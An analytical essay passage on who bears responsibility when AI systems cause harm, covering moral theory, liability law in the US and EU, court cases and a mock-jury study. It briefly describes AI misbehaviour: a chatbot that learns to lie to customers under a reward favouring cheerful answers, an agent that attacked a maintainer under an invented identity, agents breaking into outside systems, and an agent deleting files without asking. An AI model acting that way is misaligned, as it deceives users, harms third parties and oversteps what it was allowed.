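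The problem takes two forms, which call for different remedies. In the first, several people were careless, and the difficulty is tracing the fault. The manager of the booking chatbot assumed that the developers had checked for lies. The developers left that to the testers, who had only a week, and the airline assumed that a reputable firm would have tested its product. Each can rightly say that someone else should have caught the lie, but that does not excuse any of them.

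In the second form, everyone did a reasonable job with part of the information. A developer knew that the reward favoured cheerful endings, and a check-in clerk knew that three passengers that month had insisted on bookings that didn't exist. Neither fact was alarming by itself. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever should have connected the two facts, normally a manager. A firm can make them much easier to connect by naming one person for each of the six decisions before release, and by telling the clerk whom to call.

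### The person nearest the accident

Tracing fault is slow, and people often blame whoever was closest to the harm. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that here a person takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but those mistakes got more public attention than the automation, which had left the pilots out of practice and then suddenly returned control to them in difficult conditions.

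The airline with the booking chatbot could easily create a crumple zone of its own. Suppose it employs someone to supervise 40 conversations at once, and the chatbot sends a message every 30 seconds in each. She has to approve 80 messages a minute, or one every three-quarters of a second. She has the title of supervisor and a button that stops the chatbot, but nobody could do that job properly. If a false message causes a passenger to miss a funeral, it would be unfair to blame her for approving it. The manager who designed the job knew, or could have worked out, how little time she would have to check each message.

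### Standing by what you made

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that developers should take responsibility when their system hurts someone, even if they did nothing wrong. Goetze bases this on "moral entanglement", a person's tie to something outside themselves that makes it wrong to treat its effects as none of their business. For example, parents apologise when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they were watching carefully, and people can feel that they owe something for what their country did before they were born.

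This resembles Kiener's view that a blameless lorry driver owes the parents an answer, but Goetze bases the duty on the relationship between people and what they make. That seems to fit a small team that designed a chatbot and is proud of it, but its application is less clear for a contractor who spent two weeks on the payment page, or an executive who never cared what the product did. If entanglement depended on how closely people identified with their work, the most conscientious would owe the most and the indifferent would owe nothing. Entanglement therefore works better as a reason for people to take responsibility than as a way to identify who should.

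### A theorem about shares

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical argument that once AI systems are autonomous enough, responsibility can't be properly divided among individuals at all. Their model covers groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor's decisions feed a program that allocates ventilators, and its allocations affect what the doctor does next. Each member of the group gets a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, under four rules:

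1. Nobody has a share unless their action made a difference to the outcome.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee that type of outcome when they acted.
3. At least one member's share reaches some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The model scores each AI agent's autonomy between 0 and 1. The score rises as the agent acts more often outside what its supervisor would approve, and as its beliefs depend less on the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for certain outcomes, nobody in the loop can have foresight above 1 − Λ. With one doctor, two programs and a Λ of 0.8, each of the three can have a share of at most 0.2, so the shares add up to no more than 0.6, but rule 4 requires a total of 1. In a loop with n members, the rules cannot all be satisfied when Λ is above 1 − 1/n.

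The arithmetic is correct, but the rules would be impossible to satisfy even without AI. Suppose a man smokes in his neighbour's hay barn, knowing there is a 5% chance of a fire, and the barn burns down with nobody else involved. Rule 2 caps his share at 0.05, but rule 4 requires it to be 1. Most people would say he is to blame for the fire, and so reject rule 2. Someone who foresees a small chance of disaster can be fully to blame if the risk was a stupid one to take.

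Rule 4 also treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided. Tibebu and Shemtaga expect resistance to it and point out that a lower total, such as 0.5, only raises the threshold. The smoker's 0.05 would still fall short. They defend the rule partly by citing a legal doctrine under which each of several wrongdoers can be liable for all of an indivisible harm. That doctrine seems to count against them, because it lets two people each be fully liable, so their shares don't have to add up to 1.

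The link between autonomy and foresight looks doubtful too. The proof sketch relies on the inference that if a person's information barely improves their predictions of what an autonomous agent will do, they can't give the outcome a high probability. But suppose a chatbot lies about 90% of failed bookings, for reasons no one knows. The firm's information doesn't help it tell which of these customers will be lied to, but it can predict a lie with 90% confidence whenever a booking fails, which is enough to foresee the kind of harm.

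Finally, the theorem concerns outcomes that, by definition, only members of the loop affect. A manager who chose the metric and released the system a year ago may not be in the loop, in which case her share is zero. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, but a simulation that follows the model's rules can't show whether those rules are right. The theorem is best read as a reason to stop requiring individual shares both to be capped by foresight and to add up to 1.

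### Arrangements with nobody to ask

Nguyen and colleagues also hold that accountability is sometimes impossible "regardless of effort", but they base this on an analysis of 15 academic papers and then 27 interviews with AI professionals. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a mixed social and technical one. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and originally interviewed them for a broader project on AI accountability. One researcher sorted all the transcripts by theme, and the group settled disagreements by discussion.

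The result is a list of 20 conditions under which accountability fails, each with a question an auditor can ask. Some are familiar, such as systems that nobody can explain and responsibility spread over too many people. Two came only from the interviews. One is that practitioners often had no contact with accountability standards or didn't know about them, which a purely philosophical discussion could easily overlook.

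Nguyen and colleagues applied their questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions present. They drew partly on an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify the person running it, so people could point only to the software.

That is a failure of accountability, but "regardless of effort" overstates it. Interviews can show what professionals find difficult, and perhaps what they have stopped trying to do, but they can't establish that nothing would work. Nguyen and colleagues say that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. In the OpenClaw case, for example, a project could accept code only from agents with a registered owner. Whoever decides whether to allow anonymous agents can be asked to justify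 that decision. So can a firm that sets up its software and contracts so that no customer can ever find out who was in charge. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on organisations that exploit such arrangements to avoid consequences, and doing so on purpose adds to an organisation's fault.

### Would a share for the system lessen anyone's duty?

Even if a future booking chatbot understood what it was doing to passengers and deserved some of the blame, the manager would be no less to blame for what had already happened, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

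The manager's duties from then on are a separate matter, because what one person has to do can depend on what others can be trusted to do. Two lifeguards can each watch half of a pool if each trusts the other to watch the rest. Similarly, a manager could check a chatbot less often if it reliably refused to lie. Its reliability would justify the change, so a simple booking program that understood nothing but never made a false statement would need just as little checking. A chatbot that understood the passengers' interests and lied anyway would deserve more of the blame and also need more checking.

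People can lighten their own duties by delegating to responsible adults. A hospital can leave prescriptions to a qualified pharmacist without repeating all her work, partly because she could lose her licence and would have to face a patient she had harmed. A chatbot faces no comparable consequences, so this reason for relying on the pharmacist doesn't apply to it.

Even if the system were fully responsible, most of the six decisions would stay as they are. Suppose a bank pays its staff by the number of accounts they open, and some of them open accounts that customers never asked for. The staff are adults who know this is wrong, and they are fully to blame. The managers are still answerable for the bonus scheme and still have to read the complaints. If they learn about the false accounts and keep the scheme because the figures look good, their employees' guilt does not excuse them.

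The managers might still feel less guilty. Participants in a study by Köbis and colleagues became much less honest when they could leave the lying to a machine, although nobody had told them the machine would take any of the blame. A company that officially gave its chatbot a share of responsibility could strengthen that temptation, even though the people who chose the metric would have the same duties as before.

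## How law and jurors treat the system's share

Courts don't currently assign a system any share of responsibility. If the booking chatbot leaves a passenger without a seat, she can sue the airline or the software firm but not the chatbot, because a defendant generally has to be a legal person. Humans and companies are legal persons. A company can own money and send a lawyer to court in its own name, but a chatbot can't.

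This rule doesn't depend on what the chatbot understands. Companies feel nothing either, and philosophers still argue over whether they can be blamed, but legislatures made them legal persons because that was useful. Legislatures could do the same for software. The present rule requires somebody else to pay, without settling whether a system could deserve blame.

### Where the system's share goes

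In a hypothetical case, a firm trains a delivery robot to cut delivery times. The robot learns that driving on the cycle path saves two minutes, though nobody told it to drive there. It then knocks down a cyclist, who loses $100,000 in wages and medical bills.

The cyclist could sue the firm for negligence. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, list what a negligence claim generally requires under American law: a duty of care, a failure to meet it, an injury that would not have happened otherwise, a close enough connection between the failure and the injury, and damages. (They are a different team from the Nguyen and colleagues who interviewed AI professionals.) A jury would ask whether the developers should have penalised the robot for using the cycle path, or whether managers ignored complaints. The robot's behaviour is only evidence of how careful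 these people were, so if they were all careful, the cyclist bears the whole loss.

She might do better to claim that the robot was a defective product. Where product liability is strict, she has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. Justice Roger Traynor of California gave a classic argument for this in a 1944 case about an exploding soft-drink bottle. He argued that the maker can insure against such injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, which a single victim can't do. Strict liability resembles Kiener's strict answerability, except that the maker owes money rather than an explanation. No American state has enacted such a rule specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

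If a human courier had ridden on the cycle path during a delivery, the firm would normally have to pay for the courier's fault as well as its own. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, above which a defendant can be required to pay the whole award. This is the closest the law comes to what Harari has in mind, because the jury assigns the employee a separate share of fault before the employer becomes liable for it.

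But the rule requires an employee who was at fault, and in law a robot can't be careless. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless, and then treat the robot as if it were that human. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues for a similar approach in *AI and Liability* (2026), in which the law would treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, a firm that replaced its staff with software would both save on wages and avoid lawsuits.

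The system's share is most likely to disappear where the law requires a particular state of mind. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. When AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, it was unclear who, if anyone, had that intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law could leave nobody liable. That seems right for wrongs that require intent, but victims could still sue operators for negligence if they could prove carelessness.

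In Congress, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

### A product that goes on learning

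Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. He thought it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, now has a rule for almost exactly this case. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 and covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business.

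A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after release. The text published by the Council of the European Union states more directly, in a recital (one of the numbered explanations before the articles), that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

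A maker of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The maker of the robot dog will find this hard, because the defence fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and being able to send updates counts as control. If the company could still have updated the dog, it can't escape liability by showing that the dog learned to gallop only after the sale. Another recital goes further and treats a product that changes substantially through its own learning as newly released at the time of the change.

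The directive also lowers the burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured family to prove the defect or its link to the injury. The family then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The court must then presume it, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

One defence would still help some careful makers. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product or while it still controlled it. This fits awkwardly with the recital about unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile the two. The defence is narrow because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. It wouldn't cover a running robot that hits a child, because anyone could have discovered that risk,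 and it probably wouldn't cover the care-home robot that wrenched Tom's shoulders either.

Many of the learned harms described earlier fall outside the directive. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, lost data and the financial losses that follow from these. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A passenger who loses only the price of a ticket has no claim, and neither do drivers who overpaid for petrol because two pricing programs had learned to retaliate.

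Under the directive, if several firms are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and a firm can't pay less because a third party also contributed to the harm. The directive does not provide for a contribution by the product itself. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for one after the recent incidents with AI agents.

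### No defence that the AI did it

California has banned the argument that would most directly reduce people's responsibility by assigning a share to the AI system. AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

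Nobody had won a case with that argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025). Two business groups opposed the bill because they feared courts would also exclude evidence about what caused a harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The final law expressly allows such evidence, as well as evidence that other people or firms were at fault.

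So a developer can't defend herself by saying "the program chose this, not me", but she can still say "nobody could have known". That seems the right place to draw the line. The careful developer of 2005 keeps her excuse because it rests on what she could have foreseen. The banned argument wrongly assumes that whatever the program did must be subtracted from what she did. As one of the bill's supporters pointed out, it doesn't make a victim's case easier to prove, because the victim still has to show that somebody did something wrong.

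Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, courts will divide responsibility between the developers of a decision-making system and the "deployers", the businesses that use it, according to their relative fault. The rule covers only discrimination cases about important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It could apply to a system like the health-care algorithm that used past costs as a stand-in for need. A jury might assign 60% of the fault to the company that chose past costs as the measure and 40% to a clinic that ignored its own doctors' complaints, but it could not assign any to the algorithm.

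A developer isn't liable under the rule if a business used its system in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. A developer and a deployer can't sign a contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Using such a system is not a defence to breaching any other legal duty. The rule doesn't cover social media feeds, because the law's definition of important decisions leaves out advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation.

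### An airline's chatbot and Google's summaries

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to give Moffatt the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

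The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Many accounts of the case, including Schneier's, mistakenly attribute those words to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and had counted the chatbot among them. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

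Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but Rivers could decide the case without knowing whether the chatbot had learned its answer or a programmer had typed it in.

No programmer writes Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich still held Google directly liable for false statements in them (LG München I, 2026). An overview had wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). German law protects search engines from some liability for what other people write, but the court treated the overviews as Google's own content.

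PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasoning. The overviews used new wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would have left the victims with no remedy against anyone. The third ground addresses the responsibility gap, because the court took the fact that nobody had written the falsehood as a reason to hold the company liable.

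The ruling is an interim order to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The order shows who has to stop the harm, which is a separate question from who was at fault.

Google could at least foresee harm of this kind. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the overviews, and he calculates that this amounts to 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high if some searches produce no summary, but even 160 a second would be a lot.

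### Ranked posts and learned prices

Harari compared Facebook's ranker to a newspaper editor. A newspaper is liable for what its editors print, so by that comparison Facebook would be liable for what its ranker promotes. American platforms have mostly avoided such liability because Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects them from being treated as the publisher of what their users write. Schneier notes that people still argue about how the statute should apply to feeds that algorithms curate.

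Plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's design rather than its posts. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and both companies said they would appeal. The case was largely about features that people had deliberately designed to hold users' attention, such as endless scrolling, so it doesn't show how a jury would treat a pattern that only the ranker had found.

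Price-fixing law deals much less well with learned behaviour. Competition law in the US and the EU forbids competitors to agree on prices, but a seller may generally watch its rivals and match their prices. Calvano's programs exchanged no messages. If two petrol stations independently bought programs like these, drivers would pay too much, but it would be hard to say that anyone had agreed to anything. The owners would have broken the law if they had agreed on the same prices themselves. Prosecutors have a stronger case when both stations use the same supplier and know that its software coordinates their prices.

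AB 316 wouldn't change this. One of its supporters listed price collusion among the harms AI can do, but the law only removes a defense, and an owner who has broken no rule doesn't need one. Blaming the programs wouldn't help the drivers either. To help them, a legislature would have to forbid selling or using software that learns to retaliate, or make sellers liable for the prices they charge.

### What 199 mock jurors did with the AI's share

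Since courts never ask jurors how much an AI was to blame, real verdicts can't show what jurors would do with the question. Nguyen and colleagues therefore put it to 199 Americans whom they recruited online. Each participant first learned what legal fault means, including the tests for lack of care and foreseeability, and then judged two of four invented cases:

- Someone clones a woman's voice from her TikTok videos for a fake kidnapping, and her husband falls for it without checking.
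- A man passes on an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, who ignores the advice to see a doctor.
- An editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reveals it.
- An AI agent deletes business files from a shared server, whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants gave it some fault much more often for the manuscript (40% of answers) and the deleted files (37%) than for the kidnapping (16%) or the diet (10%). The researchers wrote the first two cases so that the deploying company contributed to the harm. In both, the AI also did something unwelcome without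 being told to, which may explain part of the difference.

One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost files because it had deleted them "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, but added that the AI could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the fault people assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they use every day could plan and control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, however, linked blame to perceived mind. The two findings may be compatible, since Nguyen and colleagues asked about everyday AI systems and not about the ones in the stories.

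In the second phase, the researchers explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and participants divided the 100% again without it. Three of them had given identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase, and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
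| Second phase, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A moved the AI's whole share to the company. B scaled up the other three shares in proportion. C gave the victim and the user larger shares than before and the company a smaller one. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's own share, the award would be $90,000 with A's figures, $88,000 with B's and $75,000 with C's.

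Nguyen and colleagues define "blame leakage" as the AI's share of the blame going to the victim or the user. If the company should absorb the whole share, as in A's answer, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI showed leakage (73%). The leaked blame went to the user in 31 of these, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If the other parties' shares may all increase in proportion, as in B's answer, 26 of 95 answers showed leakage (27%).

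The lower figure better shows whether people treat victims worse. When one party drops out of a list that must add up to 100, the other shares have to rise, and American courts often rescale in the same way when a party can't pay. Even the 27% may be too high, because some people may simply have changed their minds, and there was no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the leak may not be a mistake, since the researchers described the company as contributing nothing and participants could reasonably blame the user more.

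Still, answers like C's are worrying because the author did nothing new between the two phases but lost $15,000 compared with the original 10% share.

In the third phase, participants saw how their percentages determined the payout. Some learned of rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim with any fault gets nothing, or one that lets the victim collect everything from a company that bears most of the fault. The researchers suspected people would adjust their findings to get the victim paid, but answers crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not heard of the threshold.

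Those who did cross it never mentioned the money. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to secure a payment, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, a promise that wasn't in the story.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that careless deployers and users of AI should each be liable for the victim's whole award. A victim could then collect from the company even if the jury had moved the AI's share to a user with no money. This wouldn't help when the share had moved to the victim, as it did at least partly in 40 of the 97 answers. A judge could instead tell jurors to count whatever the AI did as the company's conduct, as courts do with employees. The experiment didn't test this instruction, but it would take little effort and would stop jurors from moving the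 AI's share in the first place.

(The participants answered alone, from short descriptions. Real jurors hear lawyers argue and then have to persuade each other, which could make leakage better or worse.)

Earlier studies, several of which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, also found that people blame machines, but the amount of blame varied. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared a car and both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more. In another experiment, people blamed a human, a group and a robot about equally. The amount of blame evidently depends on what people compare the machine with.

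Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, and expected developers to pay more. So someone can blame a machine and still want its maker to pay. Hans's finding that real jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but were also suspicious of injured people who sued, fits C's answer better.

### A legal person made of software

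Some people would solve these problems by letting the victim sue the AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", so that they could pay for the damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The cyclist could then claim against the delivery robot itself, and its insurer would pay.

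Registering agents as legal persons would help an injured person, who wouldn't have to find out which of several firms had made the mistake, or prove that anyone had. Registration would also give every agent an identifier, like a number plate, which would have helped the software maintainer whom an anonymous agent attacked. Companies are legal persons without having minds, so a legislature could give robots the same status without deciding whether they have beliefs.

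The main objection to making robots themselves liable is that it would protect companies. Suppose each robot has $1 million of insurance and one of them causes $5 million of injuries. If only the robot is liable, the victims lose $4 million and the firm keeps the profits from fast deliveries. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the law professor Michael Duffy's warning that companies that profited from AI could "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences of their creation". Business owners have already used ordinary companies to limit their liability in this way. In a well-known New York case from 1966, a man was hit by a taxi whose owner had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this alone was not enough to make the owner pay.

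Supporters can answer that the firm should stay liable for whatever the robot's insurance doesn't cover. That removes the objection, but it also removes most of the reason for the proposal. Car owners must carry insurance, which pays victims without anyone treating the car as a person. A legislature could require robot owners to register and insure their robots, and could set up a fund for victims of uninsured ones.

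The proposal is most useful when there is no owner to insure. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, based on medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. The scheme treats a city's advice chatbot as a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes. A system that ranks emergency patients is more like a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. Freely copied models that do little harm are foxes. Wolves are dangerous systems beyond anyone's control, such as a network of agents that earn their own money and create more agents.

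A rogue agent might have money but no owner to sue. Legal personhood would let its victims claim that money, but it would be simpler to let a court seize the agent's account, as maritime courts do with ships. Those courts have long allowed people to bring a claim against a ship itself, which the court can seize and sell to pay them. The court would not have to find that the agent had done wrong, just as people who claim against a ship after a collision are not accusing the ship of carelessness.
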